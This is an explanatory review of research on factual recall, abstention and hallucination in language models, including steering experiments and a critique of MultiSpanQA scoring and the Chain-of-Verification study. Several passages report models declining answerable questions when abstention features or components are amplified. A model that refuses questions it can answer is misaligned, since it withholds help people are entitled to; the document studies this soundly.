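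Changing how a model picks its words can also produce more correct answers. El Hamdani and colleagues restricted models' answers to a list of candidate names, such as every award in a database for a question about awards. On 19,137 questions, this raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 70B from 32.3% to 46.0% without changing its weights. The gain doesn't measure recall alone, because the list also rules out many wrong answers and makes the model use the exact wording of the reference. For the material of the Washington Square Arch, ordinary decoding gave "marble" and scored zero, while the restricted version gave the required "Tuckahoe marble".

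### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A more direct way to study recall is to find a question that a model answers correctly and then cause the model to answer it incorrectly. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B and a fine-tuned version of it, Goat-7B, in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024). They sampled five answers to each TriviaQA question. They took no correct answers to mean that the model lacked the fact, one to three to mean that it was uncertain, and four or five to mean that it had the fact.

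They kept only the questions with four or five correct answers and put three false examples in front of each. One example gave helium as the element with the symbol H. Some of the model's answers then changed from right to wrong. However, the prompt labelled the examples "wrong answer" and used the same label for the new question, so a model that answered wrongly may simply have been following the pattern.

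In the second part of the experiment, Simhi and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's internal activity in the right and wrong cases, then added it to that activity as the model answered. One version of this raised Llama 2's accuracy on a test set from 49.4% to 62.2% and barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text. The adjustment contained no facts about the particular questions, so the additional correct answers came from the weights.

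The same group used gentler prompts and newer models in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024). This time a question counted as one a model could answer only if the model got it right in all six attempts. With three false examples in the prompt, models then got 11–24% of these questions wrong, depending on the model and dataset. They still got 4–12% wrong when the prompt instead contained one correct example and an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise". With that prompt, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

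A second, almost identical instruction to be factual then corrected 17–34% of the errors that had appeared under the first. The instruction itself seems unlikely to have been harmful or helpful. Some answers are probably so unstable that almost any change to the prompt can alter them. Across all prompts, the added instruction corrected 9–51% of errors on questions the models could answer, but only 1–3% on questions they had never answered correctly.

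Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewording a question had no significant effect. The two findings are compatible because Calderon and colleagues compared overall results, and a model's average can stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse. Chain-of-Verification, which prompts a model to check its draft with separate questions, depends on a second question sometimes eliciting a fact that the first one didn't.

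An unfamiliar name can have a larger effect. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small model, about the same things under common names and rare aliases, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the model's internal state at the end of the common name into the question with the alias recovered 10.6 of those points. The model had stored the facts but often failed to recall them from the alias.

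### Recognising a name

When a model can't produce the right answer, it should abstain. To do so, it needs some internal sign that the answer is missing, and researchers have looked for one with sparse autoencoders. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

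Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

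Ferrando and colleagues then "steered" the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model by artificially strengthening a feature. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer after steering. Later parts of the network need to attend to a name to extract facts about the entity, and the unknown-entity feature also weakened this attention.

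In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. When used as a base model, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". As an assistant, it answered that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced this to "can't answer" features that are active by default in the assistant. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

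This arrangement can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Features for known entities were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to make the model answer. The evidence comes from a few chosen prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

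Che and Li examined that weakness in October 2026. They reproduced Ferrando and colleagues' main effect. On 400 questions about unknown entities, strong steering raised abstention from 33% to 79%. When they set the unknown-entity feature only at the name, to a high value that it sometimes reaches in ordinary text, abstention rose by 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Pushing the feature beyond its normal range, again only at the name, raised abstention by 12 points. Strong steering therefore shows that the feature can change the model's behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it.

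A broader signal, the average difference between a model's internal states for known and unknown entities, did better in one model. When Che and Li copied this signal from questions about unknown entities into questions about known ones, it reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention in Llama 3.1 8B but only 27% in Gemma. Removing it from questions about unknown entities eliminated only 7% of the difference in Llama and 61% in Gemma. Llama probably has other mechanisms that produce abstention when this signal is removed.

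Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, obtained a similar signal from questions about real and fictional entities and used it to make another small model, Qwen3-4B, abstain more or less often. Making the model abstain more often also led it to decline some questions it could answer.

### Answering despite signs that it should abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that settle whether it answers. They compared the scores of possible first tokens just before the response begins. Let z_c be the highest score of any token that would start an answer, and z_a the highest score of any token that would start an abstention, such as "Unsure". The margin is

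Δ = z_c − z_a

A positive margin means that the best answering token is more likely than the best abstaining token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as likely. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The margin usually distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But many unanswerable questions had a positive margin, so the models answered them even though their internal states carried information indicating that they shouldn't answer.

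Because a model's layers add their outputs together, Nguyen and colleagues could divide the margin into contributions from individual components. A small group, typically about 5% of the components, accounted for most of the decision. Those that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the balance. The researchers then amplified each group by up to three times:

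| Amplified components | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those promoting answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Those promoting abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplification reduces false answers but increases needless refusals, because it doesn't make the model better at telling the questions apart. Nguyen and colleagues got better decisions by training a small classifier on the components' separate contributions. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and needless refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The components evidently hold useful information that the model loses when it adds them up.

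The label "promoting answering" is somewhat misleading, because removing those components switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining. The researchers think this happened because the components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

A bigger limitation is the choice of questions. Two of the three datasets supply a passage that lacks the answer. The third is closed-book, but its unanswerable questions have no definitive answer. The question of where Conti was born does have one, and a model that lacks it must detect a gap in its own weights, which may be harder than detecting that a question is unanswerable. Nguyen and colleagues say that their work doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

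### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can make a model more likely to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's developers tried to reduce hallucination by including examples that encourage the model to decline to answer. The features Ferrando's team found in the base model also controlled refusals in the chat model, so this training seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already created.

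Post-training can also do harm if it introduces new facts. Calderon and colleagues say this may interfere with the use of facts from pretraining, citing *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) and a 2026 study by Kaplan and others. They also cite the 2024 paper as evidence that post-training can help models use what they already have. The effect may therefore depend on whether the training answers are already in the weights. If a model has no information about Conti, training it to answer "Florence" may teach it the fact, but it also rewards a specific answer where "I don't know" would have been appropriate.

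### What a single answer can distinguish

If a model answers "Rome" once when the correct answer is "Florence", a tester with a sound reference answer can tell that the model was wrong and didn't abstain, but not why. The weights may lack "Florence", the question may have failed to elicit it, or the model may have learned "Rome" from a mistaken web page. A single "I don't know" is just as ambiguous, because models sometimes decline questions they could answer. Even a correct answer might be a lucky guess among a few Italian cities.

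Further testing can help show whether the model has stored the fact. If it answers "Florence" in most of ten further attempts, or completes the sentence correctly when given the opening of Conti's biography, the fact is probably in the weights. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that the fact is missing, since another wording or some intermediate steps might still help the model recall it.

Questions about invented people are an exception, because they have no true answer to store or recall. If a model names a birthplace for the invented basketball player Wilson Brown, that answer alone shows that it failed to abstain.

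## How MultiSpanQA was built and how its answers are scored

When a question has several answers, a single response can contain true items, false items and omissions, so a tester has more to examine than with a single-answer question. *MultiSpanQA* (Li, Vasardani and colleagues, 2022) collected 6,536 such questions as a reading test, in which each question comes with a passage and the model has to find all the answers there. The Chain-of-Verification study later gave a model 418 of the questions without the passages, but the reference answers and scoring rules come from the reading test.

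### From search queries to lists of answers

MultiSpanQA's questions are Google queries from Natural Questions for which annotators had marked several short answers. For each query, Li and colleagues used the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answers as the passage. They dropped passages with tables because plain text doesn't preserve a table's layout. About 6,700 candidates remained.

Faults in the existing annotations were uncommon in Natural Questions as a whole but more frequent for questions with several answers. Some annotators had marked "University of Melbourne" and others "The University of Melbourne". Some lists were incomplete. For the question of which countries the Danube flows through, the passage names ten countries but the annotation had only nine, so a model that listed all ten would have lost precision for including a correct answer.

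Three trained annotators checked every candidate, following a written guide for each type of answer. They rejected 3.1% of the candidates, rewrote the question in 5.6% and changed the marked spans in 22%. To test consistency, each pair of annotators worked on the same 100 randomly chosen questions. Their average agreement on the spans was an exact-match F1 of 0.86. The annotators could see the original spans, which may have raised this figure, because two people who accept the same suggestion automatically agree.

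Some annotation mistakes remained. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Answers Should I Give?*, had people check the 653 validation questions with several answers and an equal number of single-answer questions from the expanded version. They found bad annotations in 30 of the 1,306 questions (2.3%). Their counts imply that 21 of the 30 were among the questions with several answers (3.2% of those questions). One question asks who benefited from Title IX, an American law against sex discrimination in education, and its reference lists "women" and "women playing college sports" as two separate answers.

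About 80% of the questions have two or three answers, and only 79 have nine or more, with a maximum of 21. The dataset has 5,230 questions for training, 653 for validation and 653 for testing. The reference answers for the test questions aren't public, so later studies usually report results on the validation questions.

Li and colleagues also made an expanded version with 19,608 questions, three times as many as the basic version. It adds similar numbers of questions with one answer and questions that the passage doesn't answer. For the unanswerable ones, the scoring treats "no answer" as the correct item, so a model gets credit for abstaining, which it never does in the basic version.

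### How the answers fit together

The annotators also labelled how the spans of each answer relate to one another:

| Structure | Share of questions | Relation between the spans | Example question | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 82.6% | The answer is complete only with all of them | What purpose do aircraft carriers serve for aircraft? | carrying; arming; deploying; recovering |
| Redundant disjunction | 4.5% | Each is a full answer, and all mean the same thing | When does the video game *The Force Unleashed 2* take place? | about six months after the first game; a year before the first *Star Wars* film |
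| Non-redundant disjunction | 9.6% | Each is a full answer in its own context | When was the last year they made the Toyota Matrix? | 2013 (United States); 2014 (Canada) |
| Complex | 3.1% | Each answers a different part of the question | When was the Battle of Dien Bien Phu and what was the result? | between March and May 1954; comprehensive French defeat |
| Shared structure | 0.2% | They share a word or phrase | What does Triangle Transit offer? | scheduled; fixed-route regional; commuter bus service |

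Predicting the structure is a separate task and doesn't affect the answer scores, which treat every question as a conjunction. If a model answers only "2013" to the question about the Toyota Matrix, its recall is 1/2, even though that would be a complete answer for an American. The two kinds of disjunction make up 14.1% of the dataset, so on about one question in seven, a model can lose half or more of its recall for an answer that many people would accept.

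Annotators agreed more closely on the structures (0.94) than on the spans. They sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was a conjunction or a non-redundant disjunction, which can be hard to tell apart. For example, one passage names four actresses who played Laura Horton in the soap opera *Days of Our Lives* between 1966 and 1980. A person asking who played her may want all four names or only the actress from a particular period.

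The passage usually determines how many answers a question has. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, annotators couldn't work out the number from the question alone for 543 of the 653 validation questions with several answers (83%). People who type a query into a search engine rarely know how many answers to expect, whereas the crowdworkers who wrote the questions for two older reading tests, DROP and Quoref, had the passage in front of them and often revealed the number in the question. A MultiSpanQA reference therefore contains the answers that one paragraph mentions, which may not be all the correct answers.

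### Exact match

Under exact match, an item counts as correct only if it fully matches one of the reference items. Let TP be the number of correct items a model gave, FP the number of its other items and FN the number of reference items it left out. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a model answers the Danube question with eight of the ten countries, leaves out Moldova and Ukraine, and adds Switzerland. TP is 8, FP is 1 and FN is 2. Precision is 8/9, or 0.89, recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and F1 is 0.84. Switzerland is the only factual error in the answer, but the two omissions reduce F1 by more than that error does.

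Li and colleagues micro-average their scores, which means they add up TP, FP and FN over all the questions before dividing. Questions with long lists therefore count for more. Those with six or more answers make up only 6% of MultiSpanQA but contain roughly 15–20% of the reference items. If a model gets all ten Danube countries right and then gives two wrong answers to a question with two reference items, its micro-averaged F1 over the two questions is 10/12, or 0.83. Macro-averaging, which takes the mean of the two questions' separate scores, 1 and 0, would give 0.50. *SPADER* (2026), which tests systems on multi-answer questions from four other datasets, uses macro-averaging, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those for MultiSpanQA.

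The 2022 paper gives no rule for capitals, punctuation or articles. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Correct after Answer* that exact match ignores "the", so "London Studios" matches "The London Studios". The two ways of marking the University of Melbourne therefore match as well.

### Partial match

Exact match gives no credit to an item with one word too many. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset of Open-Domain Question Answering with Multiple-Span Answers*, describe it as coarse and recommend partial match as a complement. Partial match uses the longest common substring, the longest unbroken stretch of text that two items share. For a model's item pᵢ and a reference item tⱼ, Li and colleagues define

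ret(i, j) = length of the longest common substring / length of pᵢ

rel(i, j) = length of the longest common substring / length of tⱼ

Each of the model's n items keeps its best ret score against any reference item, and each of the m reference items keeps its best rel score against any of the model's items:

precision = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ ret(i, j)

recall = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ rel(i, j)

As before, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the scores are micro-averages. The paper treats each item as a string, which implies that length is measured in characters rather than words, so the examples below count characters, including spaces.

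For the Danube answer, the eight correct countries score 1 each. Switzerland scores 2/11 because it shares two consecutive letters, "er", with Germany. Moldova is missing from the answer but gets a rel score of 3/7, because "ova" also occurs in "Slovakia". Ukraine gets 1/7 for a single shared letter. Precision is 0.91, recall is 0.86 and F1 is 0.88, compared with an F1 of 0.84 under exact match. The increase comes entirely from chance overlaps in spelling. If the rule counted shared words instead of letters, the partial-match scores would equal the exact-match scores, because each country's name is a single word.

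Coincidences can matter much more for a single item. The first answer in the table, to the question of who composed *The Blue Danube*, names the composer's father.

| Model's item | Reference item | True? | Exact match | Partial precision | Partial recall | Partial F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johann Strauss I | Johann Strauss II | No | 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| David | King David | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
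| Viet Minh victory | comprehensive French defeat | Yes | 0 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The wrong answer "Johann Strauss I" gets full precision because it is a substring of "Johann Strauss II", and its F1 is 0.97 because it lacks only one of the 17 characters. If overlap were counted in words, its F1 would still be 0.67. "Viet Minh victory" correctly describes how the battle of Dien Bien Phu ended, but it shares almost no text with the reference.

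The pair "David" and "King David" comes from *HeQ* (2025), a Hebrew reading test whose builders wanted different spans for the same answer to receive similar scores. They rejected a purely character-based measure because it skewed the results for long words and long answers, and chose one that compares answers token by token and uses characters only to judge how similar two tokens are.

Partial match is easier to defend in a reading test than it looks from these examples, because a model that copies from a passage can produce "Johann Strauss I" only if the passage mentions him, and most answers that nearly match the reference will have a word too many or too few. Without a passage, a model can produce any name or date, and one that differs from the reference by a single character may well be false.

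Lin and colleagues give an example of such near misses. The question is where the Pride of Britain Awards took place, and the reference answers are the Dorchester Hotel, the London Studios and Grosvenor House. The model MTMSN gave five items: "the London Studios in 2000", "and then later relocated to Grosvenor House", "London", "Dorchester Hotel" and "Daily Mirror". Only "Dorchester Hotel" is an exact match, so precision is 1/5, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.25. Under partial match, if the word "the" is ignored, precision is 0.63, recall is 1.00 and F1 is 0.77. A reader would learn all three venues from this answer, so 0.77 seems the fairer score. But partial match also gives 0.17 to the *Daily Mirror*, a newspaper that helps to organise the awards, because its name shares the letters "or" with "Dorchester".

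Because wrong items can earn partial credit, removing them can lower the partial-match F1. Lin and colleagues built a program that discards a model's wrong items and repairs its partly correct ones. It raised the exact-match F1 of the BERT version of MTMSN on the validation questions from 46.18% to 57.22%, but lowered its partial-match F1 from 74.30% to 73.24%. Partial precision rose by 11 points, while partial recall fell by 12.

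### Results with the passage supplied

Li and colleagues tested several models built on BERT. The simplest could mark only single spans. Better ones were taggers, which label each token in the passage as the beginning of an answer, the continuation of one, or neither. Their own model was a tagger that also learned to predict the number of answers and their structure. The table gives percentages for the basic version of the dataset.

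| Model | Exact F1 | Partial precision | Partial recall | Partial F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long span from the first answer to the last | 0.55 | 28.04 | 69.99 | 40.04 |
| Single spans, keeping those above a confidence threshold | 14.41 | 60.31 | 76.78 | 67.56 |
| Tagger | 56.45 | 75.91 | 74.53 | 75.22 |
| Tagger trained to predict number and structure | 58.25 | 77.53 | 75.49 | 76.50 |
| The same, dropping spans beyond the predicted number | 59.28 | 79.56 | 73.23 | 76.26 |

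The best exact-match and partial-match F1 scores, 59.28% and 76.50%, came from two different versions of the new model. The model with the highest partial recall had an exact-match F1 of only 14.41%. Even marking one long stretch of text gave a partial recall of 70%, because a long item can contain many reference items. Partial recall by itself is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has identified the answers.

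These scores measure how well a model extracts answers from a passage, not what it knows. A tagger can only mark words in the passage, so it can't invent a country that the passage doesn't mention, and it can't answer any question without the passage. If it wrongly marks "Daily Mirror" as a venue, it has misread a sentence, and the mistake doesn't show what it has stored about the awards.

Larger models soon did better. On the MultiSpanQA website's leaderboard for the basic version, the highest exact-match F1 is 73.13%, from October 2022, and the highest partial-match F1 is 86.99%, from December 2022. The annotators' agreement of 0.86 roughly indicates how much room for improvement was left on exact match, although that figure is macro-averaged.

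Long lists were the easiest to extract. On the expanded validation set, the exact-match F1 was 58.69% for questions with two or three answers and 76.69% for those with more than seven. Li and colleagues attribute this to writers usually presenting long lists as a simple series of similar items, as in the sentence about the Danube. A model that answers from its weights has no such list from which to extract the ten countries.

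The type of answer made a larger difference. The exact-match F1 was 72.72% for people but 29.31% for descriptions, the type the annotators also found hardest. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Its exact-match F1 was 73.1% on names of people, places and other things and 30.2% on descriptions, while its partial-match scores were 86.1% and 65.3%. GPT-3.5 often rephrased the passage or added details, even when instructed not to. Low exact-match scores for descriptions therefore reflect differences in wording as well as misreading.

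The prompt also affected GPT-3.5's scores. The table compares three prompts from Zhang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, all tested on the validation questions with the passages supplied.

| Prompt | Exact F1 | Partial F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One example (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.34 | 79.27 |
| The same, but the model first states the number of answers | 63.45 | 82.38 |
| Several examples similar to the question (Lin and colleagues) | 68.56 | 84.59 |

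From the first prompt to the last, the exact-match F1 rose by 15 points and the partial-match F1 by only 5. The two groups may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but much of the improvement probably came from closer agreement with the annotators on where an answer begins and ends. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low exact-match score with one example to disagreement over these boundaries, because they think one example is too few for a model to learn the annotators' preferences.

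A model's F1 can rise even as it gives more wrong items. When Lin and colleagues added examples to a prompt that had none, GPT-3.5's F1 rose, and its correct items rose from 1,101 to 1,246, out of 1,911 reference items. Partly correct items fell from 327 to 244, but wrong items rose from 344 to 386.

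## MultiSpanQA without the passage: the Chain-of-Verification experiments

Removing the passages turns MultiSpanQA into a closed-book test, in which a wrong item may be a hallucination. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues used it this way in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024, first circulated in September 2023). The paper mainly tests whether a model makes fewer factual errors if it checks its own draft, and MultiSpanQA is one of the four tests it uses.

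### How the method works

Chain-of-Verification uses the same language model at every step and no search engine or other source. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate its four steps with a request for politicians born in New York City:

1. The model drafts an answer. The draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. The model reads the request and the draft and writes questions to check the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
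3. The model answers these questions. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens (part of New York City) for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. The model writes a final answer that takes the checks into account, so it keeps Trump and drops Clinton and Bloomberg.

The variants differ mainly in what the model's prompt contains during the third step. In the *joint* variant, the model writes the questions and answers them in a single prompt that includes the draft. In the *two-step* variant, it answers the questions in a second prompt that leaves out the draft. In the *factored* variant, each question gets its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. A fourth variant, *factor+revise*, adds a prompt for each fact to compare the draft with the result of the check.

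The draft is hidden because each token the model generates depends on the text before it. If the model sees a draft that says Clinton was born in New York, it is more likely to repeat the claim than if it sees only the question. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) similarly reports that when models write out intermediate steps, false facts in those steps make a correct final answer less likely.

### Turning the reading test into a closed-book test

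Dhuliawala and colleagues removed the passages and kept 418 factoid questions whose answers have at most three tokens per item. They wanted questions the model had a reasonable chance of answering from its weights. One question is who invented the first printing press and in what year, and the reference answer is "Johannes Gutenberg" and "1450". "Tokens" probably means words here, since language models usually split a name like Johannes Gutenberg into more than three pieces.

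The length limit makes the test easier to score. Answers in the MultiSpanQA questions that Zhang and colleagues examined average 3.1 words, so the limit removes many of the long descriptions that a model can phrase in several ways. It also means the scores aren't comparable with the reading-test results, which cover all types of answer.

The main model was Llama 65B, a base model that Meta released in early 2023. It received a "few-shot" prompt, which began with a few worked examples. For Chain-of-Verification, the same examples also showed checking questions and corrected answers. The researchers compared Llama 65B with Llama 2 70B Chat, a post-trained model, which they gave no examples ("zero-shot") and told to list only the answers, separated by commas. Because the chat model still tended to add other text, they ran its responses through a named-entity recogniser, a program that picks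 out names of people, places and similar items.

### The results on MultiSpanQA

| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, zero-shot | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, told to think step by step | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Llama 65B, few-shot | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Llama 65B, Chain-of-Verification (joint) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Llama 65B, Chain-of-Verification (factored) | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

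With the factored variant, Llama 65B's F1 rose by 9 points, which Dhuliawala and colleagues describe as a 23% improvement. Precision and recall both rose. Deleting wrong items can raise precision but not recall, so the model must also have added correct items. This suggests that its weights held some correct answers that it did not give when first asked.

Even so, half of the items in the final answers didn't match the reference. The scores also allow a rough estimate of how many items each method produced. If the researchers pooled the items from all questions, as they did in their list tests, recall divided by precision is the number of items given per reference item:

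| Method | Items given per 100 reference items | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, zero-shot | about 310 | 40 | about 270 |
| Llama 65B, few-shot | 95 | 38 | 57 |
| Llama 65B, joint | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| Llama 65B, factored | 92 | 46 | 46 |

The factored variant had a higher F1 than the joint variant only because it found more correct items. It also produced slightly more unmatched items, so this test shows no sign that hiding the draft reduced false answers any further.

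The chat model matched about as many reference items as the few-shot base model (0.40 against 0.38), but it gave more than three times as many items. Its low precision therefore doesn't show that it had stored fewer of the answers. The comparison also can't establish Dhuliawala and colleagues' conclusion that general instruction tuning leads to "more hallucinations or incorrect outputs", because the two models differ in their pretraining as well as their post-training, only one saw worked examples, and only one had its answers extracted by a recogniser.

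The extraction alone could account for many unmatched items. Suppose the chat model had replied that Johannes Gutenberg invented the printing press in Mainz, Germany, in 1450. A recogniser might extract four items. Mainz and Germany aren't in the reference, so precision would be 0.50 even though both places are correct. Some of the chat model's unmatched items were probably false, but the scores don't show how many. Running the chat model with the same worked examples would have helped to separate the two explanations.

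### Shorter lists with fewer errors

Two other tests used list questions without passages. The first had 56 questions built from Wikidata, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", each with about 600 names in its reference list. The second, Wiki-Category, had 55 questions based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films, each with about eight answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues call Wiki-Category the harder test, though *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes it as an easier version of its source dataset because it leaves out questions that combine several conditions.

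| Test and method (Llama 65B) | Precision | Matched items per answer | Unmatched items per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, few-shot | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Wikidata, joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Wikidata, two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Wikidata, factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Wiki-Category, few-shot | 0.12 | 0.55 | 4.05 |
| Wiki-Category, factored | 0.22 | 0.52 | 1.52 |

On the Wikidata questions, the two-step variant more than doubled precision, but the average answer shrank from about 3.5 names to about one. Across all 56 questions, matched names fell by about a third, from roughly 33 to 21, while unmatched names fell by about three-quarters, from roughly 165 to 38. The variant therefore suits someone who wants to avoid false names better than someone who wants a long list.

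The Wiki-Category results look better because almost no correct items were lost, but the published figures are not fully consistent. The paper reports a precision of 0.22 for the factored variant, but the counts imply about 0.25. For the two-step variant, it reports 0.21, but the counts imply 0.49, so at least one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

Precision also depended on the wording of the verification questions. On Wiki-Category, the factored variant's precision was 0.22 when the model wrote open questions, 0.19 when it wrote yes-or-no questions, and 0.16 when the researchers used a fixed yes-or-no template. In the researchers' examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

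The fourth test was writing short biographies, scored with FActScore, which estimates the percentage of a text's facts that a reference source supports. Factor+revise raised the score from 55.9 to 71.4, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the score by the number of facts suggests about nine supported facts per biography before and after, so most of the facts that disappeared were unsupported. PerplexityAI, which could search for information, scored lower overall (61.6) but did better on the rarest facts.

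### Why 17% and 70% aren't comparable

Dhuliawala and colleagues report that about 17% of the names in Llama's draft Wikidata lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. They take this as evidence that a model can often tell a claim is wrong when asked about it on its own.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two rates measure different things. A name is correct if the person belongs on the list, while a checking answer is correct if it is true of the person named, even if that person doesn't belong on the list. For example, "Chicago" is a correct answer about Clinton, who was a wrong name for the New York list. A model could therefore answer every check correctly even if every name on its list were wrong.

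The questions also differ in difficulty. To draft the list, the model has to recall people born in a given city, while to check an answer it has to recall the city where a given person was born. Calderon and colleagues found that newer models, too, recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed.

The 70% figure also doesn't measure how often the checks led to the right decision. If the model wrongly gives Clinton's birthplace as Houston, it will still correctly drop her from the New York list, but if it gives Trump's as Chicago, it will drop a correct name. The fall from 0.59 to 0.38 matched names per answer shows that wrong answers to the checks often removed correct names.

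### Is an unmatched item a hallucination?

Dhuliawala and colleagues label unmatched names as hallucinations in their list-test results. This is risky because even a reference list of 600 names could omit correct answers. If a database records a politician's birthplace as Queens, a simple query for people born in New York City could miss that politician.

The larger problem with removing the passage from MultiSpanQA is that the passage also determined what the question meant and how many answers to expect. If a model without the passage added Jaime Lyn Bauer, who played Laura Horton in the 1990s, to the four actresses in the *Days of Our Lives* reference, its precision would fall even though the added answer is true.

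Questions with short answers can have this problem too. All four actresses in the Laura Horton reference have names short enough for the closed-book set. Questions with long lists of answers are especially likely to depend on the passage. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, annotators needed the passage to determine the number of answers for 112 of the 131 validation questions with more than three answers. The filter for factoid questions may have removed some of these, but Dhuliawala and colleagues don't mention filtering out questions that depend on their passage.

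Even the printing-press question has this weakness. Historians don't know the exact year of Gutenberg's invention, and many reference works date it to about 1440. "Gutenberg, 1440" would be a reasonable answer, but its F1 would be 0 under exact match, which counts both items as wrong, and 0.60 under the partial match that Li and colleagues defined for the reading test. Dhuliawala and colleagues don't state which rule they used for MultiSpanQA. *HACK* (2025), a later closed-book study of hallucination that used exact matching, acknowledges that this can misclassify answers that mean the same as the reference.

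Feng and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect in their sample were in fact correct. If the same were true of the unmatched items here, about 35% of the items in the factored variant's answers would be false, rather than 50%. The true share could be higher or lower, because Feng and colleagues used different questions, models and labels. The only way to find out is to check the unmatched items by hand, and there are probably only five or six hundred of them.

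That estimate assumes an average of 2.9 reference items per question, as in the validation set, or about 1,200 in all. If the items were independent, each precision score for Llama 65B would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Items from the same question aren't independent, so the real margin is somewhat wider. The rise in precision from 0.40 to 0.50 is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2-point difference in F1 between the joint and factored variants could easily be. The Wikidata test is much smaller, with about 59 names left after the two-step checks. The margin around 0.36 is therefore at least 12 points, so the order of the three variants there means little. The paper reports no significance tests.

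The Chain-of-Verification paper also doesn't say which part of MultiSpanQA the 418 questions came from. They may have come from the validation set, since the official test answers aren't public. The validation answers have been online since 2022, and Natural Questions since 2019, both before the release of Llama 65B. If these answers were in the pretraining data, the model may have learned to reproduce the reference lists, including their omissions. Pretraining on the Wikipedia passages wouldn't be a problem, because a closed-book test is supposed to measure what a model retained from such texts.

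Overlap and faulty references affect the draft and the final answer alike, since both come from the same weights and are scored against the same reference. The improvement from draft to final answer is therefore better evidence than either score alone. But the final answers may also have come closer to the reference in wording, which the extra worked examples could have caused even where the facts didn't change.

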